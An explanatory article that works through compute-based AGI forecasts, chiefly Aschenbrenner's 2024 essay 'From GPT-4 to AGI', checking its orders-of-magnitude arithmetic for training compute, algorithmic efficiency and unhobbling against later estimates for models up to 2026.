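# Forecasting AGI by adding up orders of magnitude of compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling

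## Orders of magnitude and effective compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses a similar definition, though other writers set the bar higher or lower. One family of forecasts uses compute, the computing work that goes into training AI systems, to estimate when AGI will arrive. The forecaster estimates how fast each source of progress is growing, converts each one to an equivalent multiple of training compute, adds the multiples on a logarithmic scale, and looks for the year in which the total reaches a level that seems sufficient for AGI.

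The best-known example is *From GPT-4 to AGI: Counting the OOMs* (orders of magnitude), an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published on his website, Situational Awareness, in June 2024. Ajeya Cotra used this approach in her 2020 "biological anchors" report, and Tom Davidson extended her model in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* takes a similar approach.

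### Training runs, base models and post-training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, a computer runs the model on a large amount of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. This whole process is called a training run.

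Training a model comes down to adding and multiplying decimal numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run. As a rule of thumb, training takes about two FLOP per parameter per token to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*). A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

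This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains the difference. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rated speed, 10,000 of these chips would need a little over three weeks for the run above. For scale, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

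Pretraining, the long run of text prediction, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions, since documents that contain one question often contain others. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that: tuning it on examples of good answers and on human ratings of its replies, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to success.

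Sources differ on which of these FLOP belong in the total. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counts only the final training run. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining. As of May 2024, they found that post-training usually added about 1% to pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains increasingly come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, so counting only pretraining now omits more of what makes a model capable than it did in 2024.

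### What a scaling law says

Forecasters can treat compute as a measure of progress because of an empirical regularity linking compute to loss, a measure of a model's prediction error. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.1. If the typical probability rises to about one in three, the loss falls by roughly half.

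Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many models of different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and measured the loss on text held back from training. When they divided the compute sensibly between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

L = (k / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute and k is a constant that depends on the text and how it is tokenized. The relation held while C grew by a factor of about 100 million. Throughout that range, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%.

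With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about 2^20, or a million, times as much compute. The exponent for model size is a little larger, so doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes some 10,000 times as many parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which gives these figures, attributes the law's influence to the fact that it holds over many factors of ten, which allows a developer to predict the loss of an expensive large model from cheap small ones. Because equal multiples of compute give equal percentage cuts in loss, it is natural for forecasters to count how many times compute has grown tenfold.

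The law has limits that matter for extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the top of their range but noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The textbook version therefore adds a floor:

L = floor + b × C^−α

The part of the loss above the floor forms a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents this as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes have different slopes.

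The slope also depends on how compute is divided between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that extra compute should go mostly into bigger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this left models with too little training data. Their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same compute and a quarter of the text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews later work on such estimates. One follow-up study traced the disagreement between the two papers to their small-scale experiments, and a 2025 survey found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. The finding that loss falls smoothly with compute looks secure, but the exact rate is much less certain.

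Loss is also not the same as ability. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer (2025) calls the scaling of pretraining loss well established, but the scaling of performance on tasks such as mathematical problem-solving and software engineering under-explored. When he fitted laws that predict success on such tasks from compute, the fits became stable only over the last 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of compute. An AGI forecast depends on how ability scales with compute, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence on loss.

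### Why multiplied gains add up

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. The size of a gain in OOMs is its base-10 logarithm, the power to which ten must be raised to equal the gain.

| Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Usual rounding in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 3x | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 10x | 1.00 | 1 |
| 30x | 1.48 | 1.5 |
| 100x | 2.00 | 2 |

Independent gains multiply. If a laboratory uses 10 times as much compute and also finds training methods that get 3 times as much out of each FLOP, the combined gain is equivalent to using 10 × 3 = 30 times as much compute. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so in OOMs the two gains add up to about 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

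Growth over time works the same way. A quantity that triples every year gains about 0.5 OOMs a year, or about 2 OOMs in four years. The rounding introduces a small error, because four triplings make 81x and 2 OOMs are 100x, but most of the quantities in these forecasts are uncertain by far more than that.

Counting in OOMs makes large differences look small. A forecast of 5 OOMs means ten times as much effective compute as a forecast of 4 OOMs, though the two numbers look close.

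### Effective compute

The 3x in the example came from better methods, and counting it as compute requires a definition. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, hold performance fixed and ask how much less compute a newer method needs to reach it. A method that gets the same result with half the compute is twice as good. Algorithmic efficiency in this sense has a natural unit, a multiple of compute, and can be combined with the compute itself:

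E = C × A

C is the training compute of a run, in FLOP, and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, when A equals 1. Effective compute, E = C × A, is the compute developers would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of the reference date. Measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), the growth of E is therefore the growth of C plus the growth of A.

A developer that builds a "GPT-4-level model for a tenth of the compute" has gained 1 OOM of algorithmic efficiency. If the reference is the methods behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, then GPT-4's algorithmic efficiency A is 1 and its effective compute E equals its physical compute C. The newer model performs as well with C/10, so its E must be the same and its A must be 10. If the developer now uses as much compute as GPT-4 did, with the new methods, E rises to ten times GPT-4's, and the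 formula predicts the performance that a run ten times the size of GPT-4's would have reached in 2023.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the same idea in terms of hardware. If algorithmic efficiency improves about 3x a year, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

In an early estimate of effective compute, Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest AI training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, which they had measured on image classifiers. The result was a 7.5-million-fold rise, or 5.5 + 1.4 = 6.9 OOMs. They called the estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, partly because they did not know how well image classification represented the rest of AI.

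Three features of A make forecasts hard to compare. The most basic is that A depends on the reference date. Davidson measures it from the methods of 2020, while Aschenbrenner measures it from GPT-4. If efficiency had tripled every year between 2020 and 2023, the gain would be 27x, or 1.4 OOMs, so the same requirement would be 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms and about 10^28.6 FLOP in 2023 terms.

The scope of A varies too. Ho and colleagues include only improvements to pretraining. Davidson counts all algorithmic progress as more effective compute per FLOP. Aschenbrenner limits A to improvements that make better base models and puts gains from chat tuning, step-by-step reasoning and tool use in a separate category, which he calls "unhobbling".

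The multiplier A can also differ between developers and with scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly on about a fifth of the training compute. By the formula, GPT-5's A was about five times Grok 4's, a gap of 0.7 OOMs. The paper considers estimates from pairs of models quite unreliable because so little data exists. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single multiplier with a function of compute, because some innovations help large runs more than small ones.

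### The inference that the forecasts share

With these definitions the argument takes four steps. The forecaster estimates the yearly growth of each input in OOMs, adds the rates, projects the sum forward from a reference date, and compares the result with the effective compute thought sufficient for AGI. If the rates stay constant, then

years until AGI = R / g

where g is the sum of the yearly rates and R is the distance, in OOMs, between the reference model and the sufficient level.

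Davidson splits the growth of effective compute into three rates: the growth of spending on the largest training run, of the FLOP that a dollar buys, and of algorithmic quality. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, uses the same three parts. It assumes that hardware improves 1.5x a year per dollar, investment grows 2.5x and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x. The product is 11.25x a year, which the paper rounds down to 10x, or 1 OOM. This figure is for the total effective compute available, whereas AGI forecasts usually apply the sum to the largest single run, but the arithmetic is the same. At 1 OOM a year, an R of 5 puts AGI five years away, and at half that rate it is ten years away.

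Errors in the three rates also add up. If each rate were too high by 0.1 OOMs a year, the projection would be too high by 0.3 OOMs after one year and by 3 OOMs, a factor of 1,000, after ten.

R, the effective compute sufficient for AGI, is the hardest term to estimate. Forecasters can measure past growth in the inputs, but nobody has trained an AGI, so they need another way to set R. Cotra based her estimate on comparisons with biology, chiefly the human brain. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that later algorithms only reduce that amount. Aschenbrenner looks at how much ability improved as effective compute grew from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and asks where another jump of that size would lead, without giving a figure in FLOP.

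R also depends on the definition of AGI. Davidson defines it as a system that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, while Aschenbrenner defines it as one that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. A system might meet Aschenbrenner's definition but not Davidson's, so the two forecasts would use different values of R even if they agreed on every rate.

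## How the 2024 essay adds up its total

*From GPT-4 to AGI* is the first essay in Aschenbrenner's (2024) series *Situational Awareness*. It mainly argues that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Aschenbrenner argues that effective compute will grow by about as many OOMs after GPT-4 (2023) as it did between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4.

### The argument step by step

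The essay is continuous prose, but its argument breaks down into eight premises:

1. The compute used to train frontier models has grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year for a decade and a half, and it will keep growing at that pace through 2027.
2. Algorithmic efficiency has also improved by about 0.5 OOMs a year, and it will keep improving at that pace.
3. The two rates add up to the growth of effective compute.
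4. Models reliably get better with each OOM of effective compute.
5. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs. Together with the unhobbling that turned a base model into a chatbot, this took models from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.
6. Between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, effective compute will grow by another 3 to 6 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5, so models will make another jump of about the same size.
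7. Over the same years, further unhobbling will turn chatbots into agents, systems that can work on a project alone for weeks.
8. A second jump of that size, starting from GPT-4, could well lead to AGI.

The two growth rates are extrapolations of measured trends. Some measurements also support the claim that each OOM makes models better. In his footnotes, Aschenbrenner cites a consistent scaling trend over 15 OOMs of effective compute and argues that benchmark scores follow similar trends when plotted on the right kind of graph. His example is an OpenAI plot showing steady gains in GPT-4's coding performance over 6 OOMs. Schaeffer's results suggest a less regular link between compute and ability on tasks.

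The last premise is a judgment about what a second jump would amount to. Aschenbrenner bases it on the school-age comparison, which he calls highly imperfect. He gives no probability for the conclusion. At the start of the essay he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", but near the end he writes that "we are on course" for it. The premises support the weaker claim much better, since being on course would require all of them to hold.

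### Where the ranges come from

The figures in the essay add up as follows, in OOMs:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | No figure (base model to chatbot) | No figure (chatbot to agent) |

Aschenbrenner uses Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used for each model: about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Compute grew by a factor of 75, or about 2 OOMs, from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It grew by a factor of between 27 and 133 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which he rounds to 1.5–2 OOMs. Adding the rounded steps gives 3.5–4 OOMs, while dividing GPT-4's estimate directly by GPT-2's gives 3.3–4, a negligible difference here.

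The upper figure for algorithmic efficiency, 2 OOMs, is four years at 0.5 OOMs a year. The lower figure allows for the possibility that only about two years of new methods went into GPT-4, because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022.

Aschenbrenner considers 2 more OOMs of compute very likely by 2027. That would take a cluster (a large group of chips wired together for one job) costing tens of billions of dollars. He considers close to 3 OOMs plausible, at a cost of $100 billion or more. He guesses that algorithms will add about 2 OOMs over the same period, within a range of 1 to 3.

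The second jump relies less on compute than the first. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, training compute grew by almost 1 OOM a year, about twice the long-run trend. Aschenbrenner attributes the excess to OpenAI moving from a small experiment to filling a whole data center in about a year, which he does not expect to happen again. He therefore forecasts 2–3 OOMs of compute, compared with 3.5–4 in the earlier jump, and algorithms have to make up the difference. Even if the totals match, the second jump will match the first only if an OOM of better methods improves a model as much as an OOM of extra FLOP.

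The range for the total is also wider than it would be if Aschenbrenner had treated the inputs as independent. He adds the two low ends to get 3 orders of magnitude and the two high ends to get 6, but a total of 6 requires both inputs to reach their maximum at once. The total could also be lower than 3, because that figure assumes that compute grows a hundredfold and algorithms improve tenfold.

### Four OOMs or five

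If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by 0.5 OOMs a year, they add 4 OOMs in four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess is 5, which he repeats several times, including as a factor of 100,000 over four years and, in an addendum, as "~5 OOMs in 4 years". That would require effective compute to grow by 1.25 OOMs a year, faster than the trends he asks readers to extrapolate. He does not say how the 5 divides between compute and algorithms.

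Part of the gap comes from the dates he uses. He describes the forecast period as the four years after GPT-4, "through the end of 2027", but GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly five years before that period ends. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later essay in the series, he counts from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training according to OpenAI's technical report.

| Starting point | Years to the end of 2027 | Growth at 1 OOM a year |
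|---|---|---|
| "Four years" | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4's release, March 2023 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| End of GPT-4's training, August 2022 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Either of the two real dates gives a total that rounds to 5.

The other way to reach 5 is to combine the best guess of 2 OOMs from algorithms with 3 from compute, the top of its range. The second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, supports this reading. In it, Aschenbrenner expects training clusters in 2027 to be approaching 3 OOMs larger, or more than 10 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100. He puts the GPT-4 cluster at about 25,000 A100s, so 10 million is a 400-fold increase, or 2.6 OOMs. Adding 2 OOMs from algorithms gives 4.6. But in a footnote to the same essay, he attributes roughly half of the growth in effective compute to algorithms, which would divide the 5 into 2.5 and 2.5.

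Aschenbrenner most likely counted compute growth from 2022 and algorithmic progress over four years. At 0.5 OOMs a year, compute grows by about 2.7 OOMs between August 2022 and the end of 2027, and his cluster forecast reaches 3 OOMs in about 2028. Adding 2 OOMs for algorithms gives 4.7, which again rounds to 5. If so, his best guess is a fair extrapolation to the end of 2027, but he is wrong to describe it as four years of growth.

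The difference matters because the essay's argument depends on a second jump as large as the first, which took at least 4.5 OOMs. A total of 5 reaches that minimum, but 4 does not. The formula from the previous section, years = R / g, gives the dates, where R is the size of the first jump (4.5 to 6 OOMs) and g is 1 OOM a year. Effective compute would grow by the same amount again between September 2027 and March 2029 if we count from GPT-4's release, or between February 2027 and August 2028 if we count from the end of its training. The end of 2027 falls inside both ranges, but near the start of the range counted from release. Aschenbrenner's own rates therefore support "by 2027 or a year or so later" somewhat better than "by 2027".

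### Training GPT-4 in a minute

To convey the size of the increase, Aschenbrenner supposes that GPT-4 took three months to train, and claims that in 2027 a leading lab will be able to train a GPT-4-level model "in a minute". Three months is about 130,000 minutes. If the new cluster is 1,000 times as powerful and better methods cut the required FLOP by a factor of 100, the run takes 130,000 / (1,000 × 100), or 1.3 minutes.

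| Growth in effective compute | Time to train a GPT-4-level model |
|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 2.2 hours |
| 4 OOMs | 13 minutes |
| 5 OOMs | 1.3 minutes |
| 6 OOMs | 8 seconds |

The claim therefore fits a best guess of 5 and rules out 4, so the 5 was probably not a slip. It fits less well with the second essay, where Aschenbrenner expects the 2027 training cluster to be able to train 100,000 GPT-4-level models in a year. That is a little over five minutes per model, or about 4.4 OOMs. The numbers in the series are evidently rough, and differences of half an OOM are within the precision he claims for them.

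The one-minute figure is not literal, because each training step starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so a laboratory cannot shorten a run indefinitely by adding chips. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that a cluster would more realistically train 1,440 GPT-4-level models in parallel over a day. The calculation also assumes that training compute grows only because clusters get bigger. If laboratories achieved part of the growth by running their clusters for longer, the cluster would be smaller than the total implies and the GPT-4-level run would take longer.

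### Whether the total includes unhobbling

Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs do not include gains from unhobbling. The ranges for compute and algorithms add up to 3–6 OOMs by themselves, and he describes the total as growth in "base" effective compute, with the gains from unhobbling on top. In the caption to the essay's main graph, he notes that it shows only the scaleup of base models.

The essay opens by listing three trendlines (compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling) and gives rates for the first two. Aschenbrenner then proposes to measure the growth of all three in units of effective compute, but concedes that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale as the others. He estimates only that its gains are "at least on a roughly similar magnitude". Some later accounts of the essay turn this estimate into a third rate of 0.5 OOMs a year.

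Aschenbrenner gives no figure for unhobbling in the essays of *Situational Awareness* where he counts orders of magnitude (OOMs). In the second essay he again puts algorithmic efficiency at 0.5 OOMs a year and mentions large additional gains from unhobbling, without a number. The closest he comes to one is his speculation that automated researchers might find a new way of doing reinforcement learning that is worth "a couple OOMs". In the essay on clusters, the only trend he extrapolates for the models themselves is training compute. His own summary of the series gives 0.5 OOMs a year each for compute and algorithmic efficiency, and no figure for unhobbling. The remaining essays cover security at AI laboratories, the control of superhuman systems, competition with China and a government AI project.

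A third rate would not reproduce Aschenbrenner's total either. Three rates of 0.5 make 1.5 OOMs a year, or 6 OOMs in four years, which is the top of his range. From GPT-4's release to the end of 2027, they make 7.2 OOMs, which is above it. Attributing the third rate to him is therefore a misreading, though an understandable one, since "roughly similar" suggests a rate of about 0.5. Anyone who wants to use that rate needs separate evidence for it.

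The essay gives compute equivalents for particular techniques. In the largest, 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more test-time compute might be worth about 3 OOMs more training compute, if language models could trade one for the other at the rate observed in the board game Hex. Adding those 3 OOMs would raise the essay's best guess from 5 OOMs to 8, but the essay does not add them.

Leaving unhobbling out of the sum avoids adding a very uncertain number to two better-measured ones, but it also means the sum covers only part of the argument. Aschenbrenner's AGI is something like a remote worker who can join a company, learn how it operates and finish projects alone, and he relies on unhobbling to turn a knowledgeable chatbot into such a worker. He suggests that this may not require base models much better than GPT-4. He also allows that unhobbling might fall short and produce expert chatbots instead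 of expert coworkers, so the forecast of AGI could fail even if effective compute grew by the full 5 OOMs.

The first jump included the change from base model to chatbot, which made models far more useful, so a second jump of equal size would need unhobbling of comparable value. The essay gives no number for unhobbling in either period, so readers can't tell from the count alone whether the two jumps are equal.

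### The uncertainties Aschenbrenner states

Aschenbrenner calls the error bars large, and most of his caveats concern training data. According to his first essay, Meta's Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has only about 30 trillion after simple duplicates are removed. Research he cites found that repeating the same text brings almost no further gain after about 16 passes. He sees a "very real chance" that progress stalls for lack of data, but expects laboratories to get around the problem with model-generated text and methods that let models practice on problems and learn from the results.

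A shortage of data would make each additional OOM improve the models less, even if laboratories kept building larger clusters and the count of OOMs rose on schedule. The range of 3–6 OOMs does not capture this risk, because it describes only how much effective compute will grow, not how much the models will improve.

He also acknowledges that the long-run trends may break, or that progress could be faster than he expects if a simple method lets models think productively for much longer. In the second essay he adds that automating AI research could take longer even after the models arrive, because the last tenth of a researcher's job may be the hardest to automate. He sketches a slower path in which systems automate more than 90% of the work in 2027 or 2028 and the rest a year or so later.

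In the addendum to the first essay, he explains why he still concentrates his expectations on this decade. He argues that forecasters should be uncertain about how many OOMs AGI requires, not directly about the year. If they spread their uncertainty evenly over OOMs, most of the probability falls in the years when effective compute grows fastest. He expects more than 10 OOMs over the decade, or about 1 OOM a year, which fits his two rates better than 5 OOMs in four years does.

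Aschenbrenner argues that this pace cannot last beyond the early 2030s, because by then spending on a single cluster will approach what even the largest companies can afford, chips will be fully specialized for AI, and most of the talented people who could work on algorithms will be doing so. He concludes that if the current buildup does not produce AGI within five to ten years, it "might be a long way out".

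## The first input: growth in training compute

The growth rate for training compute is the better documented of the two in Aschenbrenner's sum. He took the figure of 0.5 OOMs a year from a plot of past training runs, and ordinary progress in chips explains little of that growth. Moore's law, the trend toward denser and cheaper chips, gave 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade in its best years, while AI training compute grew by about 5 OOMs per decade. In the first essay of Situational Awareness, he attributes the difference mainly to investment, and partly to chips that Nvidia, Google and others designed specially for AI.

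In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner notes that FLOP per dollar on the best AI chips had improved by less than 10x in a decade, or under 0.1 OOMs a year. Higher spending must therefore have supplied at least 0.4 of the 0.5 OOMs of yearly compute growth, so developers' spending on their largest runs grew about 2.5x a year. He expected similar growth to continue, with chips giving about 35% more FLOP per dollar each year (0.13 OOMs) and spending growing about 2.3x. The compute premise is mostly a forecast of how much money companies will put into one cluster.

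He started from the cluster that trained GPT-4, which he equates to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and applied the trend in two-year steps:

| Year | H100 equivalents | Cost of the cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | about $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
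| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought power was the tightest constraint. He argued that American natural gas could relieve it if regulators and the technology companies' own climate commitments allowed. He did not think willingness to spend was holding anyone back, because each tenfold increase in investment had so far paid for itself.

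### The trend line and the published estimates

Epoch AI puts GPT-4's final training run at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth of 0.5 OOMs a year from its release in March 2023 gives

C(t) = 2.1 × 10^25 × 10^(0.5t)

where t is the number of years since release. The table sets this line beside the available estimates for individual models, all for the final run only.

| Model or date | Trend line, FLOP | Estimate, FLOP |
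|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI), February 2025 | 2 × 10^26 | above 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), February 2025 | 2 × 10^26 | 1–5 × 10^26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic), February 2025 | 2 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), May 2025 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI), July 2025 | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | 3.3 × 10^26 | about 10^26 |
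| September 2026 | 1.2 × 10^27 | none |
| End of 2027 | 5 × 10^27 | – |

Compute for the largest training runs kept up with the growth Aschenbrenner assumed until mid-2025. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out 2.3 years after GPT-4 and used about 24 times as much compute, which is growth of 0.6 OOMs a year. That is a little faster than Aschenbrenner assumed but slower than the 5x a year (0.7 OOMs, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x) that Epoch AI measures for frontier language models since 2020.

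These estimates are rough, including the one for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner quotes a range of 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP for that model, a factor of five, or about 1.4 years of growth at his rate. Carrying this range forward puts the trend line between 2 × 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2027.

The GPT-4.5 figure depends on guesses about hardware. Epoch AI assumed that one large OpenAI run in 2024, most likely GPT-4.5's, used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second. If the chips achieved a third of that, the run took between 1 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The low end assumes both the smallest cluster and the shortest run, and the high end assumes both the largest and the longest, so the likely range is narrower.

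For Grok 4, the chip time is better known, and the doubt is about how efficiently xAI used it. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost about $490 million at $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, which implies about 240 million H100-hours. At the chips' rated speed, they would yield about 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so an estimate of 5 × 10^26 implies that the chips ran at nearly 60% of that speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At 35%, Grok 4 would have used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is exactly on the line.

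When a developer discloses too little about a model, Epoch AI infers its training compute from its benchmark scores. This method assumes that compute predicts ability, so these estimates can't be used as evidence that it does.

No comparable estimate exists for the closed flagship models of 2026. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known run, at about half of what the trend line gives for that month. Developers had the hardware for larger runs and may have done them without saying so. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the biggest site could complete that many runs in a month. That is more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so using the whole site for three months would have supplied the 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP that the trend line gives for September 2026.

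### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The models trained with the most compute have often not been the best. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its compute, while the trend line reaches 18 times over the same period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than 3 times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform rival models.

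GPT-5 is the most striking case. Each earlier GPT used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and the AI newsletter Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Aschenbrenner's trend required much less, because a hundredfold increase takes four years at 0.5 OOMs a year, and GPT-5 came out only 2.4 years after GPT-4. But GPT-5 fell short of that too. If it used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests, it was 0.5 OOMs below the trend, or about a year behind.

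Epoch's explanation starts with how developers divided their training compute. Until 2024 most used about 100 times as much for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024 researchers found ways to use far more reinforcement learning productively, by training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still reach the same performance. In its illustration, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because it varies by benchmark and comes from limited data.

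This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, which should have produced a better model still. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a large model requires many slow, expensive experiments and a supply of high-quality training tasks that people have to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5's coding as a disaster because a smaller Anthropic model did better.

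On this account the fall in compute was temporary, because post-training could grow cheaply only while it was a small part of the budget. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could scale it up 10x every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, that would go as follows:

| Months | Post-training, as a multiple of pretraining | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
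| 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 10 | 11 |

The first hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute only doubles the size of the run. The next tenfold increase multiplies it by more than five. After that, scaling reinforcement learning takes as much compute as scaling the whole run, so it can grow no faster than the compute a developer can afford. Epoch therefore expected the old trend in training compute to return, perhaps only for a while, and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but without a compute estimate nobody outside the company can check whether it used more than GPT-4.5.

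The episode is mixed evidence for the forecast. C grew more slowly in the models that mattered most, which counts against the premise. The models still improved, and Aschenbrenner would credit that to unhobbling. However, he expected unhobbling gains to come in addition to a larger base model, and in GPT-5 they partly substituted for one.

### If all research compute counts

A final run is a small part of what a laboratory spends on developing a model. The rest goes on experiments at smaller scale, generating training data, failed runs and models that never reach the public. Denain and Wu compared the two for three companies:

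| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from documents they filed before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. The estimate for MiniMax's video models is very uncertain, and without them its share falls to about 12%. These are shares of spending. The share of FLOP going to final runs is probably higher, since chips sit idle more often during experiments.

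If final runs always used 10% of total R&D compute, counting the total would raise the trend line by 1 OOM without changing its slope. But that share probably fell in 2025. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. With Aschenbrenner's estimate that FLOP per dollar improves 35% a year, the 2025 budget buys about 2.4 times as many FLOP, a gain of 0.4 OOMs. By this measure, OpenAI stayed close to the trend of 0.5 OOMs a year even though its flagship run shrank with GPT-5.

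The broader count is a better guide to a company's capacity, but it does not fit the forecast's formula. The scaling laws relate a model's performance to the compute of the run that produced it. Experiments improve a model by uncovering better methods, which the formula already counts as algorithmic efficiency, so including experiments in C would count the same gain twice. It is also unclear exactly which compute to count. If a laboratory uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, the smaller model benefits from the large model's training compute, and Epoch leaves open whether to include it.

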